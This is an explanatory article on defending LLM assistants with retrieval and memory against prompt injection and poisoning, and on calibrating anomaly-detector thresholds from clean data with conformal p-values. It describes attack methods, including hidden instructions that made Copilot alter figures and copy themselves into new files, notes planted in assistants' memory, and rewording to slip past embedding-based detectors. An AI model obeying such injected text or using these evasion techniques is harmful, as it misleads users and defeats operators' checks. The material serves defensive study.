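# Detecting adversarial inputs with thresholds calibrated on clean data, and the limits of embedding-space defences

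## Adversarial inputs, embeddings and clean-data detectors

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has written or altered to make a system behave in a way its operator does not intend. If the system is a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, the input can look like ordinary writing, such as a request, a paragraph in a report or a line in a saved note. A common defence is to put a detector in front of the model. The detector computes an anomaly score for each input and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. Calibrating the detector on clean data means setting that threshold using only the scores of ordinary, non-attack inputs.

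Anomaly detection is decades older than language models. Dorothy Denning proposed it in 1986 as a way to spot intruders in computer systems. Attackers have also long adapted to statistical filters, and by 2004 spammers were adding harmless words to their mail to get it through. Many detectors for language systems compute their scores from something newer, embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to place texts of similar meaning close together.

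### An assistant with documents and a memory

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about topics such as leave, expenses and suppliers. When an employee types a question, the assistant searches the company's documents for the few passages closest to it, adds them to the question, and passes the combined text to a language model, which writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant also keeps a memory of past sessions as short notes, such as "works in the Lyon office" or "prefers answers in a table". It searches these notes in much the same way and adds the closest ones to the text.

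The employee's words, the company's documents and the saved notes reach the model as a single stream of text. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many of the weaknesses of such systems to this combined stream. The model has no separate channels for data and instructions, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. An attacker's text can enter the stream in three places.

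The most obvious adversarial input is the user's prompt. The attacker is then the user, perhaps a contractor with a login. According to Vassilev and colleagues, such an attacker may want output that the operator has forbidden, private information that the assistant can see, or control over what the assistant does in any other software it can operate.

The second way to attack the assistant is through a retrieved document. The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant and only has to get a text into the collection, for instance as an attachment from a supplier. If the text contains instructions meant to redirect the model, the attack is a prompt injection. If the attacker adds entries for the assistant to find so that it gives a chosen false answer, the attack is poisoning. A poisoned entry may contain no instructions, just a wrong bank account number. The two attacks overlap in practice,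 and the victim of either is often the employee who asked an honest question.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes a demonstration of this route by Håkon Måløy. Hidden instructions in a Word document made Microsoft's Copilot halve every financial figure in a report it was drafting, then copy the same instructions into the finished file in small white text. When Copilot drafted the next quarter's report with only that file as a source, it halved those figures too. Måløy's disclosure reports no use of the technique by real attackers. The demonstration complicates the idea of a trusted document, because the company's own software had produced the file that carried the attack into the second session.

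The third place is the memory. An attacker plants a poisoned note once, and the assistant can retrieve it whenever a later question resembles it. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026), a study of how to detect such notes, contrasts this with prompt injection, where the attacker needs access to each interaction. The contrast is less sharp for documents, which can also stay in a collection for years. The aim is lasting influence, sometimes just for advertising. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 real businesses, that tried to plant a promotional note in the reader's assistant, typically by telling it to remember the company as a trusted source. The links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. These were attempts, and their success varied by assistant and over time. Memory and context poisoning is also one of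 the ten risks in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which reproduces the 2026 list of a software-security project.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To find the passages "closest" to a question, the assistant needs a measure of closeness between texts. An encoder, itself a trained model, supplies it by turning each text into an embedding: a vector, that is, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training pushes the encoder to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

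$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $u\cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions.

Real encoders return hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question "How many days of leave do I have?" have the embedding (3, 4), the company's leave policy (4, 3), and the printer manual (12, −5). The question and the policy both have length 5, and their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.960. The printer manual has length 13, so its cosine similarity with the question is (36 − 20)/65, or about 0.246. The assistant therefore fetches the policy. Doubling the policy's vector to (8, 6) would not change its cosine similarity with the question, which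 depends only on the vectors' directions.

Now an attacker adds a false leave policy with the embedding (5, 12). Its similarity to the question is (15 + 48)/65, about 0.969, and an assistant that fetches a single passage fetches the false one. To get this close, an attacker can simply copy the target question into the poisoned text. The most-cited RAG poisoning attack does this word for word, according to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a study of filters against such attacks.

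Detectors use the same vectors, partly because the system has already computed them. Some flag a text if its embedding is far from those of all clean texts. Others, including Gowda's, flag it if its embedding is too close to those of users' questions, on the reasoning that a poisoned entry has to be close to be retrieved.

### Learning from clean data or from attacks

The more familiar way to build a filter is to train a classifier on labelled examples of clean inputs and attacks. Vassilev and colleagues list several open and commercial products that work roughly this way, using language models fine-tuned or prompted to judge whether an input is harmful. A trained classifier can learn what an attack does, or at least what attacks tend to look like, and it can accept an odd but harmless text because it has seen similar ones. However, someone has to collect the examples, which come from the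 past, and the next attacker can read about old attacks and write something different. Vassilev and colleagues add that these detectors can themselves be attacked, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the models they protect.

A clean-data detector can be built without collecting examples of attacks or anticipating what they will look like. It uses a sample of the clean distribution, which is the range of ordinary inputs and how often each occurs, to learn how high their scores run. Engineers have long used this approach to monitor machinery such as helicopter gearboxes, because they have plenty of normal readings but few from catastrophic failures. For the assistant, the operator might set aside some of the existing documents as a calibration set, used only to choose the threshold, and flag new documents that score above it.

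The drawback is that such a detector responds to how unusual an input is, not how harmful it is. The first document in Portuguese is unusual but probably harmless, while a copy of a genuine supplier list with one account number changed is harmful but looks ordinary. More generally, Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial examples may come from the same distribution as a model's training data. An attacker, unlike a faulty gearbox, may also try to appear normal, so the borrowed method loses some of its original justification. How much it loses depends on whether the attack can succeed without affecting the score.

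The two approaches sometimes overlap. The filter in *BiRD* (2026), for example, scores each retrieved document by a fixed rule, but the paper suggests choosing the threshold with the help of poisoned documents generated by known attacks. The threshold then depends on those attacks, even though the score does not. A clean-data detector also depends on its calibration data actually being clean. In Måløy's demonstration, a company that treated every internally produced file as clean would have put the attack into its own calibration set.

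### Counting the errors

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of attacks it does not flag, or one minus the detection rate. The table gives invented scores for ten documents arriving in the company's collection, with a threshold of 0.50.

| Document | Kind | Score | Flagged at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
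| Leave policy | clean | 0.10 | no |
| Travel expenses form | clean | 0.20 | no |
| Minutes of a sales meeting | clean | 0.30 | no |
| Supplier list with one account number changed | attack | 0.35 | no |
| Printer manual | clean | 0.40 | no |
| Market report with hidden instructions | attack | 0.60 | yes |
| Court order in old-fashioned legal language | clean | 0.70 | yes |
| Page that repeats one staff question throughout | attack | 0.75 | yes |
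| Invoice template with commands to the assistant | attack | 0.80 | yes |
| Memo padded with random characters | attack | 0.90 | yes |

The detector flags one of the five clean documents, the court order, and misses one of the five attacks, the supplier list, so its false-positive rate and miss rate are both 20%. If the threshold is raised to 0.72, the detector no longer flags the court order but also misses the market report, so the false-positive rate falls to 0% and the miss rate rises to 40%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.33, it catches every attack but flags the printer manual along with the court order, for a false-positive rate of 40% and a miss rate of 0%. The operating point is the threshold the operator deploys, together with its two rates.

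Researchers often report a third number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. The five attacks and five clean documents form 25 pairs. The supplier list outscores three clean documents, the market report outscores four, and each of the other three attacks outscores all five, which makes 22 pairs and an AUROC of 22/25 = 0.88. Random scoring would give about 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because the calculation uses no threshold, the AUROC is 0.88 at all three of the operating points above, even though they differ in how many clean documents the filter removes. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* surveys 21 published evaluations of RAG-poisoning filters, and 12 of them give no false-positive rate at the operating point used in deployment.

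An operator who has only the five clean scores can calculate the false-positive rate in this sample for any threshold, but not the miss rate, because the clean scores don't show that one of the attacks will score 0.35. The operator can build a clean-data detector without attack examples but needs them to measure its miss rate, and the measured rate then holds for attacks like the ones in the test.

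### Rewording and the adaptive attacker

Attacks in use seldom stay like the ones in the test, because text is easy to change. A meaning-preserving rewording changes the words or sentence form, but a reader would accept that it says the same thing. For example, "Staff may carry five days of leave into the next year" can become "Employees can take up to five unused days of leave over into the following year". Such rewordings are useful to attackers because an attack that keeps its meaning probably remains harmful.

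Filters that look for particular words offer little protection against rewording. The search that Microsoft recommends to security teams looks for links whose prompts contain terms such as "remember" or "trusted source", so it misses a request that makes the same point in other terms. Embeddings should be less sensitive to wording, but rewording usually still moves them somewhat, and a small move may be enough to evade a detector. Only an ideal encoder would give both sentences about leave the same vector, and therefore the same score. Suppose a detector flags any document whose similarity to a staff question exceeds 0.965. It catches the false leave policy at 0.969, but a reworded version at 0.962 gets past it and still outranks the genuine policy at 0.960. Gowda reports that, in experiments, replacing words with synonyms evaded detection, while the assistant retrieved the poisoned entries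 about as often as before.

Whether an attacker finds such a version depends partly on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows the detector, or probes it by trial and error, and adjusts the attack to it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range from full knowledge of a system, including its internal parameters (white-box), to almost none (black-box). Gowda assumes the attacker knows every number that goes into the threshold. This assumption is reasonable because a defence that works only while its settings stay secret is hard to rely on, and an attacker who can submit texts and see which ones get through learns a good deal about them anyway.

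The Word case is an example from outside the laboratory. According to Måløy's account in The Hacker News, Microsoft blocked the original wording of his instructions and then moved Copilot to a newer model, but a modified set of instructions later carried out the whole attack again. This is weak evidence about embedding-based detectors, which are supposed to recognise the meaning behind a wording, because the block concerned one wording and the article gives no details of how much the new instructions differed from the old.

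Calibrating such a detector on clean data means it can rank a new input's score among the clean scores, for instance as a conformal p-value (the rank written as a fraction). What that rank guarantees depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and a new clean input could trade places without changing their joint distribution. An attacker may also choose any phrasing that keeps the meaning, and testing covers only the phrasings that someone has tried. Covering the rest requires a certificate, a proof that the detector or system behaves correctly for every input in a stated set. Much of the certificate's value then depends on whether that set contains the sentences an attacker would write.

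## Setting the alarm threshold from clean data

Clean scores are enough to control how often a detector raises false alarms. Let $S$ be the score of a clean input, $\tau$ the threshold, and $\alpha$ the highest false-positive rate the operator will accept, say 5%. The operator wants the smallest $\tau$ for which

$$P(S>\tau)\le\alpha .$$

The threshold has to be the smallest one that meets the condition, because an enormous threshold would also meet it but would detect nothing. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg, 2021) sets up the problem this way for alarms in industrial control systems. It also cites a survey in which 68.2% of 460 anaesthetists who had deliberately switched off an alarm device gave the number of false alarms as a reason.

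In practice, the operator has only a sample of clean scores, so $\tau$ cannot be read directly from their true distribution. The common rules for setting $\tau$ differ in what they assume about scores outside the sample.

### Mean plus κ standard deviations

The simplest rule sets the threshold at $\tau=\mu+\kappa\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores and $\kappa$ is usually 2 or 3. The false-positive rate depends on the shape of the distribution. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of them exceed the threshold at $\kappa=2$, but there is no particular reason to expect scores computed from embeddings to be normal. *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection (2020)*, a study of detectors in control systems, warns that thresholds tuned on a normal assumption can produce false-alarm rates well above the intended rate.

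Cantelli's inequality gives the worst case. For any distribution with a finite mean and variance,

$$P(S\ge\mu+\kappa\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+\kappa^2}.$$

| κ | Normal scores | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 10% |
| 4.36 | 0.0007% | 5% |

With the threshold $\kappa=2$ standard deviations above the mean clean score, the false-alarm rate is 2.3% if scores are normally distributed, but it can reach 20% for other distributions. Suppose 80% of a company's clean documents score 0.20 and the other 20%, all contracts, score 0.45. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.45. A detector that flags scores at or above the threshold will flag every contract, which is 20% of the clean documents. Real scores are rarely this tidy, but scores from a collection of short notes and long contracts may well form two clusters.

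An operator who wants a guarantee without assuming a shape for the score distribution can use the inequality to set $\tau=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{1/\alpha-1}$. *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers* (Iannaccio and Vichi, 2026) bases its definition of an outlier on this formula. *Beauty and Brains* (2015), a study of odd patterns in transaction data, applies the same inequality with three standard deviations for a bound of 10%. The threshold becomes very high when $\alpha$ is small. For $\alpha=1\%$ the multiplier is 9.95, which puts the threshold at 1.245 in the contracts example. A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a detector that used it as the score would never raise an alarm at this threshold.

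The inequality also uses the true $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but the operator has to estimate both from the sample, and a single odd text can change the estimates substantially. In the earlier table, the five clean documents' scores have a mean of 0.34 and a sample standard deviation of 0.23, so the threshold for $\kappa=2$ is just above 0.80, and only one of the five attacks exceeds it. Without the court order, which scores 0.70, the threshold would be 0.51, and four of the attacks would exceed it.

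### An empirical quantile

The operator can also ignore the mean and standard deviation and take the threshold directly from the sorted scores. With 100 clean scores and $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold is the 95th score in increasing order, so 5% of the sample exceeds it. This threshold is an empirical quantile. Statistical software computes it in several ways, typically using one score or a weighted average of two neighbouring ones.

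This rule needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it cannot produce every flag rate if many scores are equal. Documents made from one template can cause such ties, because their embeddings may be nearly identical. In the contracts example, any threshold flags all the documents, a fifth of them or none. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors (2017)* gives a similar small example in which the operator can flag either no events or one sixth of them.

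On average, a threshold set from a clean sample has a higher false-positive rate on new documents than in the sample. One hundred scores divide the number line into 101 gaps, and a new clean score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Six of these gaps lie above the 95th-lowest score, so a threshold set there has an expected false-positive rate of 6/101, or 5.9%, rather than the 5% seen in the sample. Umsonst and colleagues use the general form of this classical result, which is that the $m$-th lowest of $N$ independent scores has, on average, a share $m/(N+1)$ of the clean distribution below it. The error matters most at low rates. An operator who wants 1% and takes the 99th-lowest of 100 scores should expect 2/101, almost twice the target.

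### The conformal rule

Counting the gaps between calibration scores, instead of the scores themselves, removes the optimistic bias. We assume that the $n$ calibration scores and the score of one new clean input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. We also assume, for now, that no two are equal. The new score is then equally likely to fall in any of $n+1$ gaps, counting the one below the lowest calibration score and the one above the highest.

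Now sort only the calibration scores, $S_{(1)}\le\dots\le S_{(n)}$, and flag the new input if its score exceeds $S_{(k)}$. This happens exactly when the new score occupies one of the top $n+1-k$ places in the joint ordering, which has probability

$$\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}.$$

The probability is at most $\alpha$ if $k\ge(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. The smallest whole number that satisfies this is

$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

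where the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ comes out as $n+1$, there is no such calibration score, and the detector has to use an infinite threshold and flag nothing. Ties do no harm to the bound, since a new score equal to $S_{(k)}$ doesn't exceed it. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use this rule, including the infinite threshold, in a detector for images that an attacker has slightly altered.

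For 199 calibration scores and $\alpha=5\%$, $k=200\times0.95=190$, so the detector flags a new document if it scores above the 190th-lowest calibration score. Nine calibration scores lie above that threshold, so a new score can fall in ten of the 200 possible positions above it, or 5%.

The same rule can be written with a p-value. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the version for detectors where a higher score is more suspicious. For a new input with score $s$,

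$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:S_i\ge s\}}{n+1},$$

where the numerator counts the calibration scores at least as high as $s$ and adds one for the new input itself. The detector flags the input if $p\le\alpha$. To see that this is the same rule, note that $s$ exceeds $S_{(k)}$ exactly when at most $n-k$ calibration scores are as high as $s$. In the example, a document with six calibration scores at or above its own has a p-value of 7/200, or 3.5%, and the detector flags it. With nine, the p-value is exactly 5% and the detector still flags the document. With ten it is 5.5%, and the document passes.

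A p-value gives the operator more information than a yes or no, but with $n$ clean scores it comes in steps of $1/(n+1)$, and the smallest possible value is one step. An operator whose system handles 50,000 clean documents a day may find a 5% false-alarm rate intolerable, because it means 2,500 false alarms a day, and want 0.1%, which means 50. This is impossible with 199 clean scores, because the smallest p-value is 1/200, or 0.5%, and the formula for $k$ gives 200, one more than the number of scores. A rate of 0.1% requires $1/(n+1)\le0.001$, so the operator needs at least 999 clean scores. With exactly 999, $k$ is 999, and the threshold is the highest clean score.

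### The average and the particular calibration set

The 5% in the example is an average over two random draws, the calibration set and the new input. But an operator draws one calibration set and then uses it on thousands of inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) calls the average guarantee marginal validity. The paper points out that this guarantee means the procedure works on average for many companies with different datasets, so a company with one expensive clean dataset learns very little from it about how its own detector will perform.

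How far one company can be from the average follows from a result that Bates and colleagues take from earlier work. For independent inputs with continuous scores, the false-positive rate produced by a randomly drawn calibration set has a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{rate}\sim\text{Beta}(\ell,\,n+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor,$$

with the brackets here meaning rounding down. The mean is $\ell/(n+1)$ and the variance is $\ell(n+1-\ell)/\big((n+1)^2(n+2)\big)$. For $n=199$ and $\alpha=5\%$ this is Beta(10, 190), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%, and about one in ten gives a rate above 7%. The operator can't tell from the calibration scores which kind of set this one is.

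Larger calibration sets narrow the spread of the true false-alarm rate, but strict targets need many more points because the spread relative to the target is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. According to Bates and colleagues, with 1,600 calibration points a rate above 12% is very unlikely for a target of 10%, but a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible for a target of 1%. The relative uncertainty is greater still for the operator with 999 clean scores and a target of 0.1%, whose true rate follows a Beta(1, 999) distribution and has about a 13.5% chance of being more than double the target.

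Umsonst and colleagues calculate how many independent clean scores an operator needs to collect for the false-alarm rate to lie within one percentage point of 5% with 95% probability. Their first formula, which bounds the error of the whole estimated distribution, gives 18,460. Their second uses only the variance of the rate at the chosen score and gives 4,239. They also propose using exact intervals of the beta distribution, and a normal approximation to it suggests that about 1,800 scores would be enough. The tenfold gap between the highest and lowest figures comes entirely from the method of calculation, so an operator with few clean texts has good reason to use the beta distribution directly.

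Yun and colleagues calibrated their detector on 5,000 clean images for a false-alarm rate of 5% and measured 5.58% on another 5,000. The 0.58-point difference is not evidence that the rule failed, because sampling error can explain it. Under the beta distribution, the threshold's true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, and measuring that rate on 5,000 images adds an error of similar size.

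An operator who wants assurance about the particular calibration set in use can aim for a lower average false-alarm rate. With 199 scores, flagging inputs above the 194th score instead of the 190th lowers the average rate to 6/200, or 3%. The probability that this set keeps the rate at or below 5% rises from 54% to about 94%. However, attacks that score between the two thresholds will now get through.

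Bates and colleagues develop a version that holds for every level at once, so the operator can choose $\alpha$ after looking at the scores. They raise each p-value so that, with probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, for every $t$, a new clean input has probability at most $t$ of getting a p-value of $t$ or less. They call this calibration-conditional validity. With 1,000 calibration scores and $\delta=10\%$, one of their adjustments raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377. A detector with $\alpha=3\%$ therefore no longer flags some borderline inputs that it would have flagged before the adjustment.

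### Separate data for fitting and calibration

Before scoring inputs, many detectors learn properties of clean texts, such as where their embeddings lie. If the operator then calibrates the threshold on the same texts, the rank argument fails. The extreme case is a detector that stores 199 clean embeddings and scores an input by its distance to the nearest one. Each stored text is at distance zero from itself, so all 199 calibration scores are zero, and so is the threshold. The detector then flags every new document whose embedding doesn't exactly match a stored one. Less extreme detectors also tend to fit the texts they learned from better than new texts, which makes the threshold too low.

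The remedy is to fit the detector on one set of clean texts, fix it, and then compute the calibration scores on another. The detector has then been fitted on neither the calibration texts nor the new input, so a clean input's score can take any rank among the calibration scores. Yun and colleagues split their clean images into three sets because their detector combines two scores, and they need an extra set to put those scores on a common scale before calibrating the threshold. Other choices, such as which encoder to use, should also be made before the calibration texts are scored. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several well-known anomaly detectors are unsuitable for conformal calibration because they don't apply a fixed scoring function after training.

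Splitting the clean data leaves less for both fitting the detector and calibrating the threshold. An operator who splits 400 clean documents evenly fits the detector on only 200, and the other 200 give p-values in steps of about 0.5%. Cross-conformal methods recover some of this loss by dividing the texts into, say, ten parts and scoring each part with a detector fitted on the other nine. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these methods don't carry the same exact guarantee as a single split.

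### Many inputs at once

People who review alarms may care less about the false-positive rate than about the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 10,000 documents arrive in a week, 20 of them attacks, and the detector catches all 20 with a false-positive rate of 5%. It also flags about 499 clean documents, so 96% of the alarms are false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no alarms.

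The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls this rate for a batch. With $m$ inputs and a target of $q$, the operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most the limit $kq/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. For example, suppose there are ten documents, a target of 10% and the same 199 calibration scores. The five smallest p-values are listed below, and the other five are above 0.2.

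| k | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.05 |

The largest $k$ whose p-value is within its limit is 4, so the procedure flags the four documents with the smallest p-values, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. A rule that flagged every p-value up to 10% would also have flagged the fifth. The limits loosen as small p-values accumulate because a few false alarms do less harm among many true ones.

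Conformal p-values are dependent because they are all computed from the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every new document gets a small p-value at the same time. Bates and colleagues show that this invalidates Fisher's combination test, a standard test for whether a batch contains any outliers. For a clean batch three times the size of a large calibration set, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid because it is known to work under this kind of positive dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that it keeps the false discovery rate at or below the target, on average over calibration sets.

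Small calibration sets are a more practical obstacle. If the 20 attacks in the week with 10,000 documents outscore every clean text, old and new, each attack has the smallest possible p-value, $1/(n+1)$. With a target of 10%, the limit at $k=20$ is 0.02%, so the operator needs at least 4,999 clean scores to meet it. With only 199, the procedure would flag nothing unless at least 500 of the documents outscored the whole calibration set.

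The procedure also can't run until the whole batch has arrived, so it suits a nightly check of newly added documents better than an assistant that has to answer an employee immediately. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe versions for inputs that arrive one by one as more conservative in practice, because they can't use later p-values when testing each input.

### What the calibration guarantees

The conformal guarantee is that the detector flags a new clean input with probability at most $\alpha$, on average over calibration sets, if the operator fixes the scoring function before calibration and the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable. Independent draws from one unchanging clean distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails when the kind of documents that arrive changes over time, and it can also fail when attacks are hidden among the calibration texts.

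Even where the condition holds, the bound applies to clean inputs as a whole, not to each subgroup. If 4% of a company's clean documents are in Portuguese, the detector may flag every one of them and still have an overall false-positive rate below 5%.

The guarantee does not bound the miss rate, because its derivation uses only clean inputs and attacks need not be exchangeable with them. A detector that gave each document a random number as its score would satisfy the guarantee, yet at $\alpha=5\%$ it would catch only about 5% of attacks. Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore distinguish validity, which comes from the calibration, from power, which depends on the score. Power was high in their own demonstration on a standard benchmark of space shuttle data, but the anomalies there were not chosen to avoid detection. With 1,000 calibration points and a target false discovery rate of 20%, the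 detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of the points it flagged were normal.

In experiments by Yun and colleagues, the miss rate varied widely between attacks at the same nominal false-positive rate. They attacked a classifier of small photographs and counted an attack as successful if it fooled the classifier and got past the detector, which they had set to flag 5% of clean images. An attack that used only the classifier's answers and ignored the detector succeeded on about 2% of the images that the classifier had originally got right. One that used full knowledge of both, and was designed to lower the detector's score, succeeded on 77% to 79%. The second attack was also stronger because it could follow the classifier's gradients, so knowledge of the detector may not explain the whole difference. Combining the detector with a classifier trained to resist altered images reduced this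 attack's success rate to between 6% and 7%, with the detector again set to flag 5% of clean images.

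## Scores that measure how far an input is from clean data

Calibration limits false alarms for any score, even a random one, so the number of attacks a detector catches depends on what its score measures. Most detectors score an input by how far it is from clean data, but Gowda's detector for an agent's memory flags notes that are too close to users' questions. The methods define distance differently, so they differ in which changes to an input raise the score. The supplier list with one changed account number is a useful test case because the attacker needs to alter only a few digits of a genuine document.

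### Distance in a model's activations

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations. In a text model, the embedding is usually the last layer's activations, either averaged over the text or taken from a single position. A detector can treat any layer's activations as a point and measure how far it is from the points that clean inputs produce.

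One possible score is the distance to the nearest clean point, or the average distance to the nearest few. This works well when the clean data form several clusters, such as short notes and long contracts, because an input only has to be near one cluster. However, the detector has to store the clean points and search them for every new input.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) applies this idea to the layers of an image classifier. At each layer, the method finds the training images whose activations are closest to the new image's and checks whether their labels match the classifier's answer. If the classifier answers "truck" but most of the neighbours in the middle layers are cats, the answer has little support in the training data. The method then ranks this support against that of a calibration set of clean images to get a conformal p-value. An attack gets a low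 p-value if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the activations at earlier layers among those of images of the original class.

Ordinary distance counts a step in any direction equally, but clean activations usually vary far more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the clean activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The squared distance of a vector $z$ is

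$$M(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the score is the sum of the squared deviations from the clean mean, each divided by that coordinate's variance. Suppose the clean mean is (0, 0) and the variances are 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean, but (2, 0) scores 4/4 = 1 and (0, 2) scores 4/0.25 = 16, because the first is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four. With a threshold of 5, an attack that changes only one coordinate can move the first by about 4.47 from the mean without being detected, but the second by only about 1.12. Smaller changes are therefore detectable in directions in which clean inputs vary little.

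Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used this distance on image classifiers. At every layer, they calculated a mean for each class of image and measured an input's distance to the closest mean. Their detector combines the layers' distances into one score. According to Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, the detector learned the weights for combining them from both clean and attacked images, so it is not a clean-data detector, even though the distances themselves need only clean data.

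The method may still work for the assistant, even though a company's documents don't come with class labels. In experiments on images, *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) replaced the class means with a single mean for all the clean data and found that the score worked almost as well, both on unusual images and on attacks.

The covariance matrix is a more serious problem. An embedding with 768 coordinates, a common size, has a covariance matrix with 295,296 distinct entries. An operator who estimates it from 200 clean documents gets a matrix that shows no variation in at least 569 directions, so the formula divides by zero. The operator can keep fewer coordinates or add a small constant to every variance, but either choice affects which deviations count as large, and the clean data alone don't show which deviations an attack will cause.

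### From images to text

An attacker can alter every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, but the smallest possible change to text is a whole character, and a change that keeps the spelling correct usually replaces a whole word. In *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, Raina and Gales (2022) tested two detectors designed for images, the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of the model's uncertainty, and found that they did not work well on text. The tests covered models that classify film reviews, tweets, news and encyclopedia entries, and one that grades transcripts of spoken English. The attacks on the classifiers replaced the most influential words with synonyms.

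Raina and Gales proposed a detector based on how a classifier uses its embeddings. They rank the directions in embedding space by how much the data vary along them. The classifier relies mostly on the first few directions, so an attack has to change the embedding along them to change the answer. Raina and Gales argue that replacing whole words also disturbs the middle-ranking directions, which the classifier hardly uses. They call this disturbance the residue, and a simple linear classifier can detect it. On many tasks their detector outperformed both the image detectors and earlier text detectors, though it did poorly on images. They trained it on labelled attacks, which may explain part of its advantage over a distance computed from clean data.

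The Mahalanobis distance is also of some use on text. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 detector by Yoo and colleagues that applied it to the last layer of a language model. As far as Colombo and colleagues knew, this was the only earlier text detector that needed no attack examples. They kept the last layer but replaced the distance with halfspace-mass depth. This measure divides the embedding space in two with a random flat cut and takes the share of clean texts that fall on the same side as the new input. It then averages that share over 10,000 cuts. The average is high for an input in the middle of the clean texts and low for one at the edge, where many cuts leave few clean texts on its side. The method doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix or assuming a shape for the distribution.

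Colombo and colleagues tested the score on nine attacks, three datasets and two language models, and report better detection than earlier methods. They also argue that it resists attackers who use gradients, because it changes in jumps and has no slope to follow. This gives only limited protection, because an attacker can instead try many wordings and keep those that evade the score. Attacks on text often work by this kind of trial and error, and some in the benchmark needed hundreds of tries to alter a single text.

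The attacks in all of these experiments had to make a classifier give a wrong label, which requires moving the activations across the boundary between two classes. A false entry in a document collection doesn't have to do this. The altered supplier list should produce nearly the same activations as the genuine one, and both will lie close to the company's other supplier lists. This holds at every layer, so checking more layers does little to help detect this attack.

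### Inconsistency between layers

A detector can also check whether the outputs of a network's layers are consistent with each other, instead of comparing the input with stored examples. The image detector of Yun and colleagues, whose calibration the previous section described, works this way. They propose that the small change an attacker makes to an image grows suddenly at one or two layers of the network rather than steadily across all of them.

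The tests used pairs of an original image and an altered copy, across 12 combinations of dataset and network. The change grew by more than a clean reference level at one or more layers in 3.6% of pairs with harmless alterations, such as cropping or flipping, and in 87.5% of pairs with attacks. In the attacked pairs, the largest jump accounted for about 70% of the total growth on average.

A deployed detector has only the altered copy, so it can't measure this growth directly. Yun and colleagues therefore trained small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. If $e_1,\dots,e_m$ are the squared errors of these reconstructions at $m$ layers and $\bar e$ is their average, the score is

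$$R=(\log m-H)\,\log\bar e .$$

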